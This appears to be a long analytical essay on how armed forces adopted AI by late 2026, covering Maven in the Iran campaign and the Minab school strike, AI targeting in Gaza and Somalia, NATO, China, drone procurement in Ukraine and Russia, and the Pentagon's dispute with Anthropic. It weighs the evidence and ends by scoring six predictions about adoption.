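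Faster planning helps only until something else runs short, as artillery shells did in Ukraine. Suppose a headquarters can plan 400 strikes a day, and its aircraft and missiles can carry out 600. Software that lets the planners prepare 4,000 would raise the number of strikes by only half, to 600. To work out how much AI contributed to the Iran campaign, we would need to know both limits, and Central Command hasn't published them. AI probably contributed least on the first day, when planners had had plenty of time, and more once they had to find moving launchers and replan overnight. I doubt that it explains most of the difference from 1991.

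### Three minutes per target

Arquilla estimates an average of about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks, which leaves just under three minutes for each. He isn't surprised that the bombs hit schools and hospitals, because a person with three minutes will usually defer to the machine.

The division is correct, but it gives the time spent on each target only if the whole American military considers one target at a time. If 50 teams work in parallel, each handles 10 targets a day and has almost two and a half hours for each one. Most deliberate targets had also been on file for years, so the time spent on the day of the strike was only part of the total.

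The key measure is how many hours qualified people spend on each target, which depends on how many people there are. Arquilla may be right here, because one attraction of Maven is that it needs fewer people. A CSET study of Army exercises found that about 20 people using the system could match the output of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in 2003. If 20 people were on duty around the clock, 500 targets a day would leave less than an hour of one person's time per target for everything from checking the picture to choosing the weapon.

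Arquilla's argument is also stronger at higher strike rates. He reports that the Air Force and the Army both hope eventually to strike 1,000 targets an hour. Spending the same two and a half hours on each target would take about 2,500 teams working at once. No headquarters has that many, so people would have to approve targets in batches or skip most of the checking.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian officials put the toll at 175. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that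 the American investigation was nearly finished and promised an unclassified version (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The Pentagon hadn't released it by November 26.

Some facts about the Iran school strike are fairly well established. Satellite images show that the school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis that found a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had a website and was active on social media. But people briefed on the military's preliminary findings said Central Command had used coordinates based on outdated data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*.

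Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had built and checked the target list. The sources thought AI might have prevented the strike, since software can compare old and new satellite pictures and an internet search would have found the school. Nobody has established whether reviewers asked for such a comparison.

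Later reports give the software a larger role. In July, three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that these warnings were alerts in the Pentagon's targeting software. In October, Bloomberg reported that military records still labeled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven had then recommended the site for attack on the first day. People involved in the internal review said some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

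These accounts are compatible. An outdated label written by a person could have entered a database, and Maven could have turned it into a recommendation that busy people approved. AI would then have helped carry a human error through to a strike. Goldfarb and Lindsay had warned about this combination of clear instructions and poor data. In 1999, without any AI, a wrong address led to the deadly bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Planners might have struck the school even without Maven, because the compound had probably been on the target list for years.

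The Pentagon had also removed some of the people whose job was to catch such mistakes. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to The Intercept (2026). Bloomberg's sources said civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site. The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has also sharply cut its testing of major weapons systems. None of these cuts required AI, but a military that expects software to make targeting more accurate may find them easier to justify. It will then have fewer people who can tell whether the software is working.

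Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He thinks AI can speed up such errors if it only copies what staffs already do. He said militaries rarely ask developers for features that would help protect civilians, so they don't get them.

### Target production in Gaza

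The best evidence that people may spend very little time reviewing each target comes from Gaza. Israel has used several systems there, including the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender, which scores people on how likely they are to be militants. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine. The officers said Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

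At that rate, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. The officers said the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, which would be 3,700 people. The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender is only a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The interviews were anonymous, and outsiders can't inspect the records. But the 20-second figure comes from someone who said he did the work, so it is stronger evidence of hasty review than Arquilla's three minutes.

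Gaza also illustrates the difference between producing targets and striking them. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that software had raised this to 100 a day during the 2021 war. That is about a 700-fold increase, though it compares peacetime with war. Strikes increased much less. Israel hit 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, about four times the daily rate in 2014, when it hit between 5,000 and 6,500 in 51 days of fighting.

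Arquilla blames the deaths of tens of thousands of civilians partly on officers who deferred to the Gospel. Deference may well have contributed, but the rules of engagement seem at least as important. Abraham's sources said that in the early weeks the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant, a number that commanders chose. Even a perfectly accurate list of militants would have led to enormous loss of life under that rule, particularly since the army often bombed people in their homes.

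The software let Israel keep bombing when it would previously have run out of targets, but it didn't produce a quick victory. Israeli strikes killed many Hamas commanders, yet the group still controlled part of Gaza when a ceasefire took effect in October 2025, after two years of war. Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader and the most wanted man in Gaza, died in October 2024 after ground troops ran into him by chance.

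### Before and after Maven in Somalia

The record in Somalia is longer because the US military brought Maven's computer vision to a base there in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years on either side of that date, using strikes documented by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Airwars and The Intercept published the results in November 2026. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), except those in the last row, which are derived from the others.

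| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and the other 19 came from more deaths per strike. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be due to chance. With so few strikes, a change that large would appear about one time in four even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

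Other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which reportedly ended a rule that commanders be nearly certain a strike wouldn't harm civilians. The administration also let lower-level officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on contractors. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) found that reported strikes increased dramatically after the March decision. Maven arrived nine months after that decision, so Shabibi's "before" period includes strikes made under both the old and new rules.

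US Africa Command offered another explanation in 2019, saying that Somali forces had become more capable and were gathering intelligence that led to more targets (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*, 2019). The command counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018. Its annual total reached 63 in 2019 and did not exceed that until 2025, when it jumped to 124, according to DeCamp (2026), in *US Bombs Somalia for 81st Time This Year*. That jump, the largest in the period, came under a president who wanted more strikes. If better AI were the main cause, strikes should have kept rising after 2019, because Maven improved a great deal during those years.

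Shabibi doesn't claim that Maven caused the deaths. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so he can't compare those that did with those that didn't. The study is stronger evidence against the claim that AI makes bombing safer for civilians. If Maven had greatly reduced harm per strike, the data would probably show some sign of it, though looser rules could have hidden a modest reduction. This was also an early version of Maven. The journalist Katrina Manson, whose history of the project Shabibi draws on, writes that the first models detected fewer than 30 percent of objects in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes fewer than 10 percent.

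### Aircraft saved

The strongest evidence that AI helped in the Iran war concerns the protection of American crews. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee in May that a small team had built a warning tool on the first day. Top-secret intelligence about Iranian threats used to take 20 to 30 minutes to reach a cockpit or a drone's control station, because people had to prepare a version the crew was cleared to see. With AI "bots" preparing that version under human supervision, it took two or three seconds. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports Conley's claim that data showed the tool had saved many aircraft over 60 days.

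This is plausible because the problem was delay. A jet flying at 900 kilometers an hour covers 375 kilometers in 25 minutes, but less than one kilometer in three seconds. A warning about a missile battery is useless once the aircraft has flown past it. The task also suits the software, since the intelligence already exists and only has to reach the right people in a form they are allowed to read.

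But Conley didn't publish the data, and it is hard to count aircraft that would otherwise have been lost. By mid-May, Iranian fire had brought down two crewed American aircraft, an F-15E and an A-10. NATO also lost two crewed aircraft to enemy fire in 78 days over Yugoslavia, without any such tool. Iran's defenses and the number of flights were different, so the comparison doesn't refute Conley's claim, but low losses alone can't prove it.

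### Faster strikes and the result of the war

Cooper says the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. The strikes did enormous damage. The country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died on the first day, but his son took over. In late November, O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz, which was effectively under blockade. Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's defeat in the midterm elections.

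By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. A military with a faster kill chain reaches the end of its list sooner, but the speed doesn't make the remaining targets more valuable or help a president decide what to do if the enemy doesn't give in. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory." The forecasters of the 1990s had also expected speed and precision to bring quick victories.

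Defenders of military AI can answer that a bad strategy is not a fair test of the tools used to carry it out. Maven was not built to decide whether bombing would make Iran surrender. Air campaigns without ground troops have often failed to force a government to give up something it considers vital, so this one might have ended the same way with or without AI. If so, Arquilla's verdict that AI-aided air power failed reflects the limits of air power much more than those of AI.

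I think this reply is right, but it also weakens the case for discontinuity. Advocates can't dismiss the war's result as irrelevant and also treat the first day's thousand targets as proof that AI has transformed warfare. A faster way of running a headquarters is a large change in method, but to count as an RMA it would also have to make the older method uncompetitive. Nobody has shown that an American air campaign planned the old way would have ended differently.

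The tool and the strategy may also be harder to separate than the reply implies. Leaders who believe they can destroy a thousand targets in a day may be more willing to start a war, and they can easily measure its progress by counting targets destroyed. Feldstein's comment suggests that something like this happened in Washington. But that is one former official's interpretation, and presidents overestimated what bombing could achieve long before Maven existed.

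A fairer test would measure results that targeting can affect directly, such as how many Iranian launchers American forces destroyed before the launchers fired, or how many strikes hit the wrong place. Central Command could compare those figures for targets that Maven proposed and targets that analysts found without it. Even good results would come from a war against an enemy that couldn't contest the air, and Marshall raised the same objection to the lessons of 1991. Answering it would require results against an opponent that had its own AI and struck back at American headquarters just as fast.

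## How armed forces are adopting AI

An armed force can buy an AI tool in a year and then take decades to reorganize around it, so buying, using, rewriting doctrine and reorganizing are separate stages of adoption. By late 2026 the United States and NATO had bought AI tools and put them to use faster than the histories of electricity and the aircraft carrier would suggest. Doctrine and organization had changed much less, except in Ukraine and Russia, where drones contributed more to the changes than AI did.

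### What the Pentagon has bought

The Pentagon's spending on Maven is well established. In 2024 it awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million, and in May 2025 it raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion, according to a news story carried by LexisNexis. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes a March 2026 memo in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg backed making Maven a "program of record", a status that brings stable funding. Many military software projects never get that far. The memo also gave the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office full oversight of the system, which it had shared with an intelligence agency, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

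Money for autonomous weapons is less certain. The Pentagon's 2027 request included $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, roughly what the Marine Corps spends in a year. DefenseScoop reports that the acting comptroller called the budget the largest American investment ever in drones and defenses against them. But the group's money depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) found that none of the congressional spending bills relied on reconciliation.

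The House Appropriations Committee offered the group $1 billion, less than 2 percent of the request, and gave $1.4 billion to a task force that counters small drones. *Coons* (Beinart, 2026) reports that on November 23 the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee said Congress was out of time for reconciliation. Lawmakers still hadn't settled the budget for the fiscal year that began on October 1.

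The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends extra money for drones, but through ordinary annual budgets. The committee complains that the Pentagon had committed only half of an earlier one-time sum almost a year after Congress approved it. A large request or an approved budget therefore doesn't show that troops have new weapons. In 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years through its Replicator program, but it delivered hundreds.

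### Who uses it

GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives staff access to commercial language models, opened in December 2025. An official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) said about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used the platform. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published the same week, cites another official's figure of more than 2 million users in a single week. The officials must have counted differently, since a week's users can't outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform. By either count, more than half the department has at least tried it.

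Trying a chatbot takes little commitment, however, and officials introduced this one mainly for office work. About half a million people, or one in six, use it nearly every day. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that around the time of the strikes on Iran, Pentagon users consumed 20 billion tokens a day, counting the words and pieces of words that a model takes in or produces. Averaged over 3 million people, that is roughly 5,000 words per person per day, about the length of a long memo.

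Maven is closer to the fighting. It had "tens of thousands" of users in 2024 and more than 100,000 by September 2026, and every American combatant command uses it. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) describes its spread into logistics, readiness and budgeting, where it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Ding and Dafoe would expect a general-purpose technology to spread in this way.

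One obstacle is the amount of computing hardware needed to run large models for millions of people. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that putting AI into everything scared him because neither the department nor industry had the capacity for it. He wants staff to use smaller models where those are good enough.

### What NATO's staffs do differently

NATO chose Maven in the spring of 2025 and planned to start using it within 30 days, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). The system reached "full technical operational capability" about 14 months later, on June 22, 2026, and also received security accreditation for NATO's classified network, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), posted that August.

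Software can meet its technical requirements before people know how to use it well. In March Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of NATO's headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, told Janes that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, published on November 30, credits Maven only with initial operating capability.

AI has changed some staff work. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* reports that more than 50 applications went into use on the system during 2025. Organizers of the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026 used Maven to automate the script of events and the opposing force's responses. Planners at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre also use Maven to connect the data sets behind their scenarios, according to the Centre's *Joint Warfare Centre Advances AI in NATO Training and Exercises*.

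A country may give NATO a satellite image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting. According to SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Maven can read a tag on the image and keep it out of the targeting displays, so staff no longer have to remember the restriction. This safeguard works only if the tag is correct. At Minab, Maven reportedly recommended a school as a target because of an old label that nobody had corrected.

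Maven had more than 10,000 NATO users by mid-2026. Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, told Forces News that generals and admirals support the change, but that a "frozen middle" of officers at his own level resist it and prefer to "stick with the PowerPoint". His job is to promote Maven, so he may be underrating their reasons.

The next generation of officers may be more open to advice from AI. The West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment didn't reject advice just because it came from a machine, though they were more willing to follow an adviser they believed had been well tested. NATO's security accreditation of Maven could mislead such officers, because it allows the system to run on a classified network but doesn't measure how often its recommendations are correct.

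### Doctrine in NATO and the United States

The Senate Appropriations Committee calls the American military's use of battlefield lessons in training and doctrine "slow and incomplete". The clearest changes so far concern careers. In December 2025, the Army created an officer specialty in AI and machine learning. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon planned to issue direction to all the services on robotics career fields by December 4, 2026. A manual that told brigades to attack differently because of AI would be stronger evidence of new doctrine than these career changes are.

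Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the NATO task force's chief of AI, told SIGNAL Media that radio made the biggest difference between the two world wars, because it let tanks coordinate with aircraft and so restored maneuver. He thinks the war in Ukraine is still at the stage of the First World War and wants Maven to provide the missing coordination. Germany's 1940 campaign partly supports him, but Germany had reorganized its forces as well as installing radios, whereas NATO has put Maven in headquarters that are otherwise largely unchanged.

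### Intelligentized warfare in China

China's armed forces give AI a central place in their official theory of war. They divide modernization into mechanization, which added engines; informatization, which added networks; and "intelligentization", in which AI helps forces sense, decide and act at every level. In intelligentized warfare, people would set the aims and machines would do more of the fighting and much of the coordination. Each side would try to confuse the other's decision-making or make decisions faster. The government wrote in its 2019 defense white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon".

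Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, describes "dissipative warfare", a theory Wang Ronghui proposed in articles from 2023 and 2025 in the Chinese military's newspaper. Its aim is to create disorder in an enemy's military, political and economic systems faster than the enemy can restore order. Ruzic thinks that under this theory, Western human review and certification are delays to exploit.

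A newspaper article is not a military order, though, and American officers made similar claims about networks in the 1990s. There is less evidence of what Chinese units can do. Ruzic cites a March 2026 exercise off Zhuhai in which a group of uncrewed L30 boats coordinated patrols and interceptions. China also paraded robotic aircraft, submarines and four-legged machines through Beijing in September 2025. The parade shows that these weapons exist, and the exercise shows that the boats can work under chosen conditions, but neither shows how many units have them. Ruzic also cites a large 2024 exercise around Taiwan, but coordinating ships, aircraft and missiles doesn't require AI.

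Contracts give a better view of what the Chinese military wants. CSET researchers examined more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and found that the winners included many private companies as well as the state-owned arms makers. In April 2024, China also created an Information Support Force to run its military networks. The new force may help the military adopt AI later, but it is more a part of informatization than of intelligentization.

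### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would spread robotic systems through the American forces in what he called "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*). It would be the 12th combatant command. It would work across all the services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*), and each service would create its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

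Vincent obtained a November 30 memo with the timetable. The planners must consult Congress about the command's powers by December 31 and send the president a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027. They want the command to reach initial operational capability (a first working version) by October 1, 2027.

A new combatant command with these powers requires a law. The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a bill that would permit one, called the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command. If Congress passes no such law, Hegseth will probably delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. A command set up this way could start work, but a later secretary could undo it more easily than one created by law.

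The planners call their effort Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415. Hegseth said an outnumbered English army won it with "a new technology — the longbow", but the English had already used the longbow at Crécy 69 years earlier. They won at Agincourt because the French attacked across mud into a prepared position, which makes the battle a better example of force employment than of a technological revolution. Vincent points out that France eventually won the war.

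The command's mission is also mostly about drones. The memo focuses on cheap uncrewed systems that industry can build quickly and in large numbers, an approach called precise mass. Those systems could have a lot of AI on board or hardly any.

A separate command could protect drone units from services that would rather buy crewed aircraft and ships. US Special Operations Command, which has its own budget for equipment, has similarly protected commandos since the 1980s. The danger is isolation, which hurt British naval aviation after the new air force took it over in 1918. The service components are meant to prevent this, but their success will depend on how often ordinary brigades and fleets train with the new systems.

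### Units and manufacturers in Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine has connected soldiers and manufacturers much more directly. Charities such as Come Back Alive and the government's United24 platform raise private money to meet specific units' needs within days. Brave1, a government program, gets commercial technology into combat within weeks. Developers work close to the front and update their software while the fighting continues.

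Ukraine's government also lets units choose some of their own equipment. A unit uploads video of its strikes, officials award points for confirmed hits, and the unit spends the points on drones and other equipment in Brave1's online market. Manufacturers quickly learn from these purchases which products soldiers want. The scheme favors results that a camera can record, so a unit that prevents an attack by laying mines may earn fewer points than one that films a strike on a truck.

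Russia's system relies more on direct contact between the army and a few favored manufacturers. The manufacturer ZALA makes the Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and explodes. According to Ruzic, the company's engineers respond within weeks when operators find that the drone has too little range or a weak radio link. In 2024 the defense ministry set up Rubicon, a center that tests drones, trains crews and sends its own units to fight. Russia made its drone forces a separate branch in late 2025, more than a year after Ukraine.

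### Does scarcity make armies deadlier?

Ruzic argues that such pressures produce deadlier forces than Western abundance does. He compares three procurement systems and treats Ukraine's as a separate wartime case.

| System | What it puts first | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | Testing, legal review and technical quality | 5 to 10 years from concept to use | Few weapons, at high prices |
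| Russian | Getting weapons into combat and then improving them | Changes within weeks | Poor reliability, little oversight, dependence on smuggled parts |
| Chinese | Both quality and speed, through close ties with civilian firms | Apparently fast, but unmeasured | Outsiders can see little of how it works |
| Ukrainian | Units' immediate needs | Days to weeks | Hard to copy without a war for survival |

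His main evidence is the Lancet, a Russian attack drone that costs about $30,000 to $35,000 and has destroyed artillery and air-defense systems worth millions. Open-source trackers had documented about 2,800 strikes by mid-2024, and Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7 percent.

The 77.7 percent figure is probably too high for Lancets in general. Trackers depend heavily on videos that Russian units choose to publish, and those units probably publish few videos of drones that lose their signal or crash in a field. If trackers recorded half of all Lancets launched, and the unrecorded ones all missed, the true hit rate would be about 39 percent. A hit may also damage the target without destroying it. The figure is also weak evidence about AI, because an operator usually chooses the target and watches the drone's video.

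Ruzic's argument about cost still holds at a much lower hit rate. At 39 percent, a $35,000 Lancet costs about $90,000 per hit. He compares the Lancet with a hypothetical $30 million Reaper that destroys 100 targets, at $300,000 each. But he made up the number 100, and a Reaper that destroyed 1,000 targets would cost $30,000 for each, plus its missiles. He wants the Pentagon to judge weapons by cost per effect. That measure would be useful if it also counted missed shots, supporting aircraft and the value of what was destroyed.

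The broader claim that scarcity makes armies deadlier is weaker. Ruzic compares one of Russia's most successful weapons with typical Western programs, a bias toward winners that also affects histories of military revolutions. He also acknowledges that he has inferred the Chinese system from outside. His figure of five to ten years describes Western weapons better than Western software, since GenAI.mil reached more than half of the Pentagon's staff in about nine months. Despite its quick improvements, Russia has suffered record casualties for almost no territory, partly because Ukraine adapts quickly too.

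His distinction between wartime and peacetime systems is more convincing. The urgency of the war lets Ukraine accept risks that voters and courts elsewhere wouldn't. A country at peace can evidently speed up production for another country's war more easily than it can reorganize its own army. British drone deliveries to Ukraine grew from 10,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025, while Britain's defense procurement minister, Luke Pollard, wants to cut procurement from six years to two.

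### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon could adopt AI this quickly because civilian companies had already built it. GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reports that it later added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Ding and Dafoe's history of electricity suggests that this civilian base is a great advantage. It also means that the military depends on companies that have views about how their products should be used.

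Anthropic, whose model Claude summarizes documents for Maven, asked for assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). In August, a California court had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

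The majority's concern reflects a difference between AI and electricity. A company that sold a navy a generator in 1900 had little control over it afterward, while the developer of an AI model may decide how it responds to certain requests and when to replace it. But the developer's limits could also keep the military from using a model for work it does badly, since the developer may know better than a general how often the model fails.

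The United States has so far had enough companies to find replacements when such disputes arise. Palantir took over Google's role in Project Maven, and GenAI.mil offers three models without Claude. NATO has prepared for the problem by keeping its data on its own servers and choosing a platform that can run different models, including those of the French company Mistral. Switching still takes work, because staff must test a new model and learn where it fails. According to the LexisNexis story, Maven's use of Anthropic's technology could complicate wider adoption. A platform that makes the models replaceable may also leave a military more dependent on its maker, Palantir.

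Russia is in a much weaker position. It puts smuggled Nvidia computers into its drones, much as it relied on imported electrical parts before 1914.

### Scoring the six predictions

The history of earlier innovations led to six predictions about AI.

1. Borne out. Software for a single task would become routine faster than naval radio, which took the British 14 years. Maven took about nine, from the start of the project in 2017 to routine use in every American combatant command by early 2026.

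2. Borne out so far. The first widespread uses would fit existing structures, and analysts and planners would get AI before any military cut crewed weapons to pay for it. Office work and Maven account for most known use. The nearest thing to a counterexample is Hegseth's April 2025 order to shrink the Army's crewed attack helicopter units and add drone swarms, but analysts had been using Maven for years by then.

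3. Too early to judge. Before 2031, no major force at peace would redesign most of its combat units and headquarters around AI. None has. The Autonomous Warfare Command would contradict the prediction only if it changed how most brigades, ships and air wings are built.

4. Borne out for drones, and too early to judge for AI. A force in a war it could lose would create new units and doctrine within about two years of a serious failure. Ukraine's drone branch met that deadline, and Russia founded Rubicon about two years after its retreats of 2022. Most of the drones in these units still had human pilots.

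5. Too early to judge. Single AI tools would reach poor states and armed groups quickly, while a wide range of uses would not. Cheap parts make the first half plausible, but nobody has counted how many different tasks each force does with AI, and the test isn't due until 2035.

6. Too early to judge. Among states with similar models, those with the most civilian AI engineers to draw on would gain the most, which favors the United States over China. The American record of everyday use is impressive, but there are no comparable figures for China. Ruzic and Ding also disagree about whether China moves civilian technology into its forces well. CSET's contract data show that many private firms take part, but not how well their products work.

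None of the six predictions has failed, but this deserves only modest credit. The first two were made in 2026, after Maven had spread, so they were much safer than they would have been in 2017.

### Faster than the historical lags

If adoption means buying and using software, it has been faster than the historical lags imply. Language models reached more than half of the Pentagon's staff less than four years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Electricity took much longer to become part of ordinary military work, and on Ding and Dafoe's timetable, AI would remain in its slow early period until around the 2050s.

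Armed forces haven't reorganized for AI unusually quickly. Britain formed its Tank Corps in July 1917, ten months after tanks first fought, whereas the Autonomous Warfare Command will start work ten years after Project Maven began, if it meets its deadline. Forming a tank corps was also easier than redesigning combat units around the tank. Germany didn't form its first panzer divisions until 1935, and the equivalent for AI would be combat units redesigned around what the software can do.
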